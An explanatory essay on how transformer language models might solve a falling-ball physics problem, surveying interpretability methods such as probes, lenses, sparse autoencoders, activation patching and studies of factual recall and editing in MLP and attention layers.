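# How a transformer answers a physics problem: recalled laws, learned procedures or heuristics

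## The question, and how a transformer processes a problem

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Almost all of them use the transformer, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. These models answer many school and university physics problems correctly, although nobody programs the laws of physics into them. They have only numerical weights adjusted during training, and it is far from obvious how a model uses those weights to solve a physics problem. It may recall a law, put in the values and calculate, as a student would, or it may reach the right number some other way.

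Here is a simple case. A 3 kg ball falls from rest through 20 m. With g = 10 m/s² and no air resistance, how fast is it moving at the end? Kinematics gives v² = 2gh = 2 × 10 × 20 = 400, so v = 20 m/s. Energy conservation leads to the same place: the ball loses mgh = 3 × 10 × 20 = 600 J of potential energy, this becomes ½mv², and v again comes to 20 m/s. But a model could skip both calculations. Drops of 20 m suit people who write exercises, because 400 has a clean square root, and a model may well have met "20 m" beside "20 m/s" often enough to learn the pairing. (With g = 10, 20 m is the only height at which the two numbers coincide.)

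So we can tell almost nothing from the correct answer about how the model reached it. Changing the problem helps somewhat. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6 m/s², the same fall ends at 8 m/s, and a model that relies on the pairing will still answer 20. Changing the ball's mass to 7 kg should not affect the answer. But a model that passes these checks could have learned more pairings, or a rule that works only for ordinary heights. *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (2026) starts from the same difficulty, that a correct output does not show whether the model represents or uses the governing physics.

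Asking whether a network has learned a physical law also raises several questions that are easy to confuse, and *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) separates them. A network may predict a physical system accurately without having learned the governing law. It may contain a representation of the law that its computation does not use. Or it may use the law, but only in the narrow range of conditions its training data covered.

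### From words to a predicted number

Before the network runs, a tokeniser splits the problem into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, numerals or punctuation marks. Each token has an index in the model's vocabulary, and that index selects one row of a large table called the embedding matrix. The row is a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers in a large model.

From then on the model keeps one such vector at each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which some papers call a feed-forward network), and it updates the vectors like this:

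u = x + Attention(x)

x′ = u + MLP(u)

Here x stands for the vectors entering the layer, u for the same vectors after attention, and x′ for the output passed to the next layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the update in this form, leaving out the normalisation steps that keep the numbers in a workable range.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. To update a position, a head computes a query vector for it and compares the query with a key vector from that position and from every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of information the head copies from that key's position. The shares are softmax(q·k/√d), where q and k are the query and key, d is the number of entries in each, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. At the end of the ball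 problem, a head that supported the kinematic route would give large shares to "20" and "10" and a small one to "3".

The MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a weight matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Researchers often describe these layers as key-value memories that hold learned associations.

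After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. One run from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so an answer such as "20 m/s" takes several passes.

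Because layers only add to the stream, the final scores can be split into a sum, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). The sum has one term for each attention head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. A researcher can therefore measure how much a particular head raised the score of "20" relative to "30". However, the terms are not independent, because a late layer's contribution depends on what the earlier layers added to the stream.

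### What a database lookup would require

People often say that a model "looks up" a formula. Taken literally, this compares the model to a database, and a database lookup has four properties. It starts from an explicit query. The query matches a discrete record, which someone could edit or delete without changing the other records. The records are stored separately from the program that processes them. The lookup returns the record unchanged. A student who finds v² = 2gh on a formula sheet is doing something close to this.

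A transformer's embedding step fits the description rather well. The token's index is the query, and the row it selects from the table is the record. The table does no processing of its own, and the row comes out as training left it (older architectures then add a vector that marks the token's position). But each row represents a token such as "ball" or "20", not a law of physics.

The rest of the network fits badly. In an MLP layer, the same weights hold the information and carry out the transformation, and the result is added to a vector that already contains other information. Attention uses queries and keys, but a head returns a weighted blend from many positions and draws only on the current text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens the residual stream to an addressable memory, in which attention heads write to some subspaces and read from others. That comparison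 is reasonable if "memory" means working memory, since the stream holds vectors for the current text. A law that the text never mentions has to come from somewhere else.

Models may still recall laws. A person who remembers v² = 2gh would also fail most of the four tests. A more modest term is parametric recall, which means producing information from the trained weights instead of copying it from the prompt. The prompt in the ball problem gives the mass, the height and the value of g, but not the relation between height and speed. If the model uses that relation, it must get it from its weights.

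### Four accounts of the answer

The textbook account is that the model recalls one or more laws and combines them with the given values. If this is right, the answer should follow the formula under any sensible change to the problem, giving 30 m/s for a fall of 45 m, 8 m/s on the Moon, and the same speed for a heavier ball. The internal states should carry quantities that belong to the law, such as v² = 400 or an energy of 600 J, and the same states should appear when the problem concerns a dropped stone or a diver. Any mistakes should mostly be in arithmetic. A model that recalls the right relation but miscalculates the square root of 740, for a fall of 37 m, still fits this account.

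On the heuristics account, the model combines many partial rules instead of applying a single law. It may have learned that higher drops give higher speeds, that a fall of a few storeys ends somewhere between 10 and 30 m/s, and that exercise answers tend to be round numbers. Each rule is crude, but together they can single out 20 m/s. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a real example in addition, where Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, has some internal features that favour sums ending in 5 and others that favour sums near 50. If the heuristics account is right, a model should do well where practice problems are common and worse at unusual values, with errors that look plausible. The account is hard to refute because a large enough collection of rules will match a law's predictions over any range that a researcher has tested.

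A model could also have learned a general, reliable procedure that no textbook would print. For the ball, it might advance the speed and the position in small steps of time until the total distance reaches 20 m. Such a model would not need the number 400, and its errors should depend on the length of the fall and the size of the steps. A small network has learned something comparable. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula had ten clauses and at most five true-or-false variables, and the model classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. The standard efficient algorithms for this problem follow chains of implications, but the transformer parsed the clauses in its first layer and then evaluated the formula by going through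 possible assignments of true and false. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so the method is practical at that size, but the number doubles with every further variable. A learned procedure of this kind can be nearly perfect on problems like those it was trained on and have no way of extending beyond them.

The remaining account is that the answer depends on the written working, the intermediate steps that a model generates as text before its answer. Each forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can follow one another inside it. Writing the steps out gets around this limit, because once the model has written "v² = 400", those tokens are part of the input and attention heads can copy from them. If this account is right, forbidding the working should reduce accuracy on harder problems, and changing the written 400 to 900 should change the answer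 to 30 m/s. If the model had already reached its answer before writing anything, the edit should make little difference.

More than one of these accounts can hold for the same model. A model could recall v² = 2gh from its weights, write down 400, and get from 400 to 20 with a heuristic about familiar squares. It could also answer the 20 m problem from a memorised pairing and the 37 m problem from the law. So it makes more sense to ask which account holds for a given stage in a given model than which one is true of language models in general.

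### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone rarely distinguishes between the accounts, so researchers examine the activations, the numbers the network computes on a particular input. The simplest tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. For example, a researcher runs the network on hundreds of falling-ball problems, saves the activation vector at some layer and position, and trains a probe to predict the ball's speed from it. If the probe works on new problems, the vector contains information about the speed.

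*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information in later computation, and that the probe may extract it in a way unrelated to the model's own processing. For the ball, the curve of speed against height between 15 m and 25 m is so nearly straight that a line joining its ends is never off by more than 0.2 m/s. A linear probe could therefore appear to find the speed in a vector that holds only the height. A similar problem arose in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, a study of Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Across 72 prompts, the internal states grouped neatly by physical mechanism, but an audit found that numerical comparison explained the grouping equally well.

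Another approach translates the vectors in intermediate layers into vocabulary tokens. The logit lens, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it, takes a vector from the middle of the network, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to produce a ranking of tokens. If "energy" or "400" ranks high in a middle layer during the ball problem, that is a clue to the route the model takes. Middle layers may encode information differently from the last layer, so later versions of the lens try to correct for this. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two of them. The tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that small changes at a layer have on the top of the network, estimated once from web text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the second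 method as inserting an averaged transfer operator before the unembedding.

A lens can only produce tokens, so it may miss a quantity with no single-token name, such as the ratio of height to g, even if the model represents it. When a concept does appear in a reading, the model still may not have used it. To test this, the viewer in *MicroLens* lets the user edit the state at any cell and see whether the output changes.

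Sparse autoencoders deal with a different obstacle. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, by storing them as overlapping directions in the same vector, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expands the vector into a much longer list, typically 16 to 128 times as long according to Zhang and colleagues, in which only a few entries are active at once, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Its training minimises

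‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

where x is the original vector, x̂ the reconstruction, a the long list of feature activations, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises activity. With luck, one entry responds to falling objects and another to square roots. The reconstruction is never perfect, and broad features can swallow narrower ones. The labels come from people, or from other models, who look at the texts on which a feature is active, and they get some wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first took a feature for numbers ending in 6 plus numbers ending in 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5, and that was in addition, where they could check every case. A feature labelled "energy conservation" deserves more suspicion.

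To find out what the model uses, a researcher has to intervene. Activation patching starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, here a fall of 20 m and a fall of 45 m. Since 2 × 10 × 45 = 900, the answers are 20 and 30 m/s. The researcher runs the 45 m prompt, saves one internal state, inserts it at the same place in a run of the 20 m prompt and lets the rest of the network finish. Zhang and colleagues write the effect as

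ΔF = F(do(o ← õ)) − F(o)

where o is the original state, õ the one that replaces it, and F a chosen output, such as the score of the token "30". If the answer moves from 20 to 30 m/s, the state carried something about the fall that the answer depends on.

A better choice of prompts can narrow down what the state carried. Suppose the researcher inserts the state from the 45 m prompt, with g = 10, into a run about a 20 m fall on the Moon, where the correct answer is 8 m/s. If the state carries only the height, the model should answer 12 m/s, since 2 × 1.6 × 45 = 144. If it carries the finished speed, the model should answer 30 m/s. A similar test can distinguish the textbook routes, because only the energy route has an energy value to replace. A 6 kg ball loses 1,200 J over a 20 m fall. If that value is patched into a run about a 3 kg ball, a model that calculates through energy should answer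 about 28 m/s.

If patching shifts the model's answer from 20 to 30 m/s, the result fits the law and a memorised pairing of 45 m with 30 m/s equally well. Distinguishing the two requires testing many heights, including unusual ones. A null result is only weak evidence that a component is not involved, because other components may carry the same information. Each patch also needs its own forward pass, so searching a large model thoroughly takes a lot of compute.

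Chen and colleagues applied a stricter version to a small transformer that turns motion-capture recordings of a walking person into radar spectra. It isn't a language model. They tested the Doppler relation f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the radar's wavelength, by scaling v by a range of factors and measuring whether the frequency in the model's output scaled with it. Then they looked for a set of components that was both sufficient and necessary for the model's response. Sending the altered motion through that set alone should reproduce the response, and sending it through all the other components should not. Half of the model's 18 components recovered 91% of its agreement with the law. The range of speeds limits what this result shows, because the radar resolves speeds only up to 2.6 m/s and the training data already reached 2.24 m/s, so the test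 could speed up the motion by a factor of only about 1.16.

Attribution graphs are the most ambitious of these methods. Ameisen and colleagues train a replacement for the MLP layers, built from sparse features, and use it to diagram which features influenced which others on one prompt. With this replacement, their 18-layer test model produced the same most likely token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, then prune the diagram, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. For the ball, such a graph might show a path from "20" and "10" through a feature for free fall to the token "20".

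The graph would not show why the attention heads attended to the height and not the mass, because the method treats attention patterns as fixed. Choosing which numbers matter is a large part of the physics in such a problem. The correction terms appear in the graph as unexplained error nodes, and inactive features are left out even when their inactivity mattered. The stand-in model also may not reach its output by the same mechanism as the original. To check, Ameisen and colleagues strengthen or suppress features and compare the results with the graph's predictions. The predictions are reasonably accurate for effects a few layers later and much less accurate for effects many layers later.

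Palumbo and colleagues propose a higher standard for claiming to know a network's algorithm. The description must match the network at every step, closely enough that errors do not build up, and replacing any step of the network with the corresponding step of the description must barely change the output. Their evidence for meeting this standard comes from a two-layer network and a single task. Ameisen and colleagues offer their graphs of larger models only as partial descriptions.

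## How stored facts are recalled from the weights

Most of what researchers know about how models recall facts from their weights comes from facts simpler than v² = 2gh, such as the city where the Space Needle stands or Angela Merkel's mother tongue. These facts each have a named subject and a one-word answer, so researchers can test thousands of them. This research is the best guide we have to how a model might recall a law, although laws differ from these facts in important ways.

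### Keys and values in an MLP layer

Researchers usually look for stored facts in the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the calculation in such a layer has almost the same form as a neural memory, a component that designers of some earlier networks had added on purpose. Without the bias terms, the calculation is

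MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

Here x is the vector at one position. Each key k comes from the layer's first weight matrix and each value v from its second. The product x·k is large when x matches the key, and f is a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. So the layer adds up its value vectors, giving the most weight to those whose keys best match x. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those in attention.

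As an example, take a made-up layer with three keys and an input vector x with three entries. The first entry is high when the text describes a fall, the second when the task is to find a speed, and the third when the text is about electricity. For the ball problem, let x = (2, 1, 0). For simplicity, let each value be a list of amounts to add to the scores of the tokens "gravity", "energy" and "motion".

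| What the key responds to | Key | x·k | Weight after ReLU | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (3, 2, 0) | (6, 4, 0) |
| Questions about speed | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Electric circuits | (−1, 0, 2) | −2 | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (6, 7, 4), so "energy" gets the highest total score, even though it does not have the highest score in any of the three values. In a real layer, the vectors are much longer, and a value is a vector in the residual stream that affects token scores only after the unembedding.

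Real layers blend their values in the same way. Geva, Schuster and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. A typical input activated between a tenth and a half of a layer's pairs. In at least 68% of examples, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every value in it. In the remaining examples, the predicted word was often a common one such as "the" or "of", which suggests that individual pairs may store very frequent patterns whole.

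The researchers sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 training texts that best matched each one, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a topic, such as television programmes. The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, a value's top token was the word that followed its key's best-matching text at most 3.5% of the time, compared with about 0.0004% by chance.

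The pattern *ends with "substitutes"* is far from a fact about the world, let alone a law. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer. That caution seems right to me, because any MLP layer of this shape fits the formula, even one with random weights.

### Tracing a fact through the network

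Interventions provide stronger evidence. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The method runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times. The first run is normal, and the model predicts "Seattle". The second adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", and the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The third, a form of activation patching, repeats the noisy run but restores a single internal state to its value from the normal run. The resulting rise in the probability of "Seattle" is the effect of that state.

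Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP contributions at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add memorised properties to it, and that attention later copies those properties to the end of the prompt.

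They then tried to rewrite facts at these layers with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they compute a key k\* that stands for the Space Needle and search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

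where Λ is a vector chosen so that Ŵk\* = v\*, and C summarises the keys that ordinary Wikipedia text produces, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time after an edit.

Causal tracing can also hide differences in how a model reaches its answers. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates exact recall from heuristics and guesses, and finds a clear peak in the middle MLP layers only for exact recall. Predictions based on heuristics did not depend on any particular position in this way. A pooled sample, with about a third of each kind, reproduced the familiar peak. A researcher who traced only the pooled sample could conclude that the model recalls facts when it is guessing. The same mistake would be easy to make with a mixed set of physics problems.

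### From the subject to the answer

Later work divides recall into three stages. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises this account and then tests part of it. A name often takes up several tokens, so early attention layers first gather information about it at its last token. Early and middle layers, mostly through their MLPs, then add information about the subject to the vector there. Finally, attention at the last position of the prompt, which has received information about the relation, extracts the requested attribute.

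Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) provide much of the evidence for the second and third stages in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it answered correctly. When they stopped the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. This suggests that in "Beats Music is owned by", information from "is owned by" reaches the last position before information about Beats Music does.

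Researchers measured enrichment by applying the logit lens at the subject's last token and calculating the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced it by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

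Attention promotes the answer from a low rank in the subject's enriched vector. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the update from at least one attention layer had the final answer as its top token. When an attention layer extracted the answer this way, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens in the subject's vector. Some of the knowledge also seems to be stored in the attention heads rather than the MLP layers, even in the models that made the MLP account popular. In 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights already mapped part of the subject's name to the answer.

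*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that extraction combines contributions from several components, making it less orderly than the three stages suggest. The experiments mainly used Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of tokens connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to "is in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and the MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because all of these contributions raise it, though most of them could not determine the answer alone.

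They illustrate the principle with divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score if a number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 score above zero, although neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6.

Additive recall can also promote irrelevant answers. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", an attention head still raises the score of "basketball". If a model recalled formulas in this way, the description of a fall might promote several formulas about falling, and the question "how fast?" might promote several that give a speed. Both cues would promote v = gt and v² = 2gh, so the model would have to choose between them using the fact that the problem gives a height and not a time. This is speculative, but it could be tested by checking whether the wrong formulas that a model nearly chooses relate either to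 the situation or to the quantity asked for, as they should if the account is right.

The mechanism also seems to work in only one direction. Other researchers had found that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and Chughtai and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The circuit they describe retrieves B from the tokens of A, but contains nothing that would let the model retrieve A from B. They call this evidence indirect, and their data set was small and handwritten, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that can complete "the kinetic energy of a moving body is" will also recognise ½mv² when it appears without its name.

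### Where facts are and where edits work

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where facts are stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this separately for each of 652 facts that GPT-J could recall. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work better at layers where the tracing effect for that fact is strong.

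They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. The average edit score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. They also tried other versions of the editing task. In one that closely matched the conditions of causal tracing, the tracing effect had some connection with success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

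A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the fact was stored there. Chughtai and colleagues mention a suggestion that ROME may just add a "loud" fact that drowns out the old one.

The location also seems to vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models. In the GPT and LLaMA models it presents in detail, restoring early MLP layers after adding noise helped most to recover the answer, consistent with Meng and colleagues' findings. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, early attention layers mattered more. The Qwen and DeepSeek results are not fully independent, because the DeepSeek model is a distilled version of a Qwen model. The results also depended on the method. Restoring early attention in these models helped a great deal, but replacing its output with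 the noisy version barely hurt. Attention's role became clear again only when Choe and colleagues set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero.

### Finding the layers that a fact needs

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg look for a minimal set of layers that have to process the subject before the model can answer, whereas these location studies look for the layer that stores a fact. They call this set a minimal attribute-computation path. They tested 2,000 prompts on each of two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The models answered all of these prompts correctly with a single token.

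Take "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", to which the model answers "German". The researchers first find out when the processing of "Angela Merkel" can stop. An operation called lock takes the output of some layer at the positions of the name and copies it into every later layer at those positions:

O(e, ℓ + k) ← O(e, ℓ) for every k > 0

where O(e, ℓ) is the output of layer ℓ for the entity e. Later layers can still use the name's representation, but they can't develop it any further. If the model continues to answer "German", the representation was ready by layer ℓ. The earliest layer that passes this test marks the end of the path.

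The second operation, isolate, tests which earlier layers are necessary. It requires a matching prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". The researchers choose a few layers and run the Merkel prompt so that only those layers process her name. The first chosen layer receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", and each later one receives the output of the chosen layer before it. The layers in between receive the activations for Bill Gates, so anything they pass on to later words is about him. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need the layers in between to process Merkel's name.

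Hochman and colleagues search for the path by skipping as many layers as possible at each step. In their illustration, the representation is ready at layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English". A jump to layer 4 works, and from there the search can skip to layer 8.

The search can also continue after the representation is first ready, and often finds a second path. The table gives averages for the primary path and this alternative. Path lengths count the embedding as one step.

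| | LLaMA 3.1 8B, primary | LLaMA 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

For most facts, then, several layers must process the subject, and they finish fairly early in the network. The claim that paths skip layers holds for 78.6% of Qwen's primary paths but only 33.1% of LLaMA's, so about two-thirds of LLaMA's primary paths use every layer up to where they end.

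The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of LLaMA's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. Hochman and colleagues then joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one. At least one hybrid worked for 35.4% of prompts in LLaMA and 32.8% in Qwen. A layer in one path therefore does not always have a single counterpart in the other, and sometimes several layers perform the function of one.

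They also tested whether the representation at the end of a path is enough by itself. They gave it to all later layers but gave every earlier layer the activations for the other person. On primary paths, LLaMA then lost the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In these cases, later words also depended on intermediate versions of the name's representation, from before the path had finished. Replacing the finished representation led to the loss of the right answer in more than 99% of cases, so it was almost always necessary but often not sufficient.

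These results could explain the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit at any of them could change the answer, regardless of where tracing locates the fact. Hochman and colleagues propose this explanation but did not test it with editing experiments.

Their evidence for redundancy has two weaknesses. They showed that the alternative paths work when an intervention forces the model to use them, but they acknowledge that the model may never use them in an ordinary run. The depth of these paths also depends on the method. When they gave the skipped layers an earlier state of the same name instead of information about another person, the alternative paths ended at about layer 18 in LLaMA and 21 in Qwen, several layers later than before, while the primary paths hardly changed. On the other hand, their search tries only some of the possible combinations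 of layers, so the models may contain more working paths than it found.

### How far recall resembles a database lookup

Factual recall is only partly a response to a query. Attention heads in the upper layers do something like an explicit database query, combining information about the relation and the subject at the last position. But when the subject comes first, as in "Beats Music is owned by", the model adds related information to the subject's representation before it has read the relation. Some heads later promote attributes that don't match the relation, such as Michael Jordan's sport when the prompt is about something else.

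The best evidence for discrete records is that ROME can change a particular answer, and Meng and colleagues report that the change carries over to paraphrases while largely sparing other subjects. However, Hase and colleagues show that an edit can work even when it is made away from where tracing locates the fact. The alternative paths also suggest that disabling one route may leave another intact, so overwriting an answer does not necessarily delete the record.

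Storage and processing overlap in attention as well as in the MLP layers, since the heads that extract facts also encode some of them. The two are even harder to tell apart when recall follows a path through several layers, because a necessary layer might supply part of the fact, prepare the subject's representation for a later layer, or turn the result into a form the rest of the network can use. Isolate does not distinguish between these roles.

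The process these studies describe is closer to reconstructing a fact than to returning a stored item unchanged, although "retrieval" is a reasonable description of what the model achieves. MLP layers blend hundreds of values, and the answer emerges from a sum of contributions, many of which also favour wrong answers. In about half of the cases that Hochman and colleagues tested, even the finished representation of the subject was not enough to produce the answer.

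### From named subjects to described situations

All of this evidence concerns facts about people, places and organisations. "Angela Merkel" occupies a definite position in the prompt, so researchers can corrupt it, replace it or follow it through the layers. The ball problem has no equivalent phrase. The word "ball" does very little to identify the law, since the same law applies to a stone or a diver. The formula v² = 2gh applies because the problem combines a fall from rest, a known height, no air resistance and a question about speed, and these details are spread over the whole prompt. The formula is also longer than a single token, and the model has to match its symbols to the right numbers before using it. In a problem that needs two laws, the model would also have to chain one result to another.

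Comparable studies of recalled formulas, theorems or physical constants are hard to find. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) comes somewhat closer. It uses 300 questions about financial compliance, medical protocols and transport regulation. In 182 of them, the model has to apply a rule to the circumstances described, while a superficial cue favours the wrong answer. Marín added either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each question and compared the internal states. In LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B, the two models where the method worked cleanly, copying the state from the correct run into the incorrect one, one layer at a time, did not consistently restore the correct answer at any group of layers.

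The result fits the idea that models spread such knowledge over many layers, but Marín notes that it also fits a local mechanism that the patches missed. The experiment forces an answer on the model and tests how the model processes it, so it reveals little about how the model finds a rule.

Researchers could adapt the existing methods to physics. Isolate requires two prompts that match in length and layout but have different answers, so a suitable pair might use the same numbers in two situations that require different laws. Researchers would have to intervene on all the words that define the situation, not only on one name, and repeat the test with stones, divers and unfamiliar objects. They could also compare these prompts with ones that name the law directly, such as "the formula for kinetic energy is", which are much more like the facts in the studies above. If the model relied on different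 layers for the two kinds of prompt, then studying how it recalls a formula by name would reveal little about how it recognises when to use one. Supplying the formula in the prompt would be a simpler way to test whether recall limits a model's performance, though it would not show how recall works.

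## Traces of physical laws inside language models

The ball problem describes a situation without naming the law that governs it. The closest evidence on how a language model gets from such a description to the physics comes from materials science. In *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, published in July 2026, Markus Buehler gave Gemma 4 E4B written materials problems. He wanted to know which concepts its internal states contained, whether those states changed as a physical law requires, and whether altering them would change its answers.

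To find the concepts, he took 50 held-out test descriptions of materials and translated the model's hidden states into vocabulary tokens, both directly and through a Jacobian lens. Even with the target words left out, nine out of ten families of physical mechanism could be identified blind from the resulting word lists. In an invented example, a description of a metal part that cracks after a million small loads might bring up tokens related to fatigue without using that word. The concept rankings were consistent across three separately fitted lenses, so the result does not depend on one particular fit.

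The model evidently recognises the kind of situation the text describes, which is a necessary step towards choosing a law. But a list of words is much less than a law, and how much we can conclude from it depends on how the lens works.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens to find the concepts that a model is in a position to put into words. A small change to the vector at some layer spreads through the remaining layers and changes the final vectors at that position and at later ones. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes what the vector generally disposes the model to say with the use that the model makes of it in that prompt. To isolate the general part,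 Gurnee and colleagues average the matrix over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for all t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the vector at position t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the vector that leaves the last layer at position t′. The reading is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm the final normalisation. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this becomes the logit lens. The two lenses agree in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives intelligible words at earlier layers, where the logit lens often doesn't.

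The average only approximates a network that is far from linear. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) connects it to the best possible linear readout and works out how nonlinearity and unusual distributions of activations make the two differ. A lens also fits only the model checkpoint it was estimated on (*U-Space*, 2026), so one estimated on Claude can't be used on Gemma.

### What the lens finds in Claude

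Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the model's activation vector, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

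They also gave Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top of the ranking at successively later layers. If a model solved the ball problem the textbook way without writing anything down, we might hope to see 400 reach the top at an earlier layer than 20.

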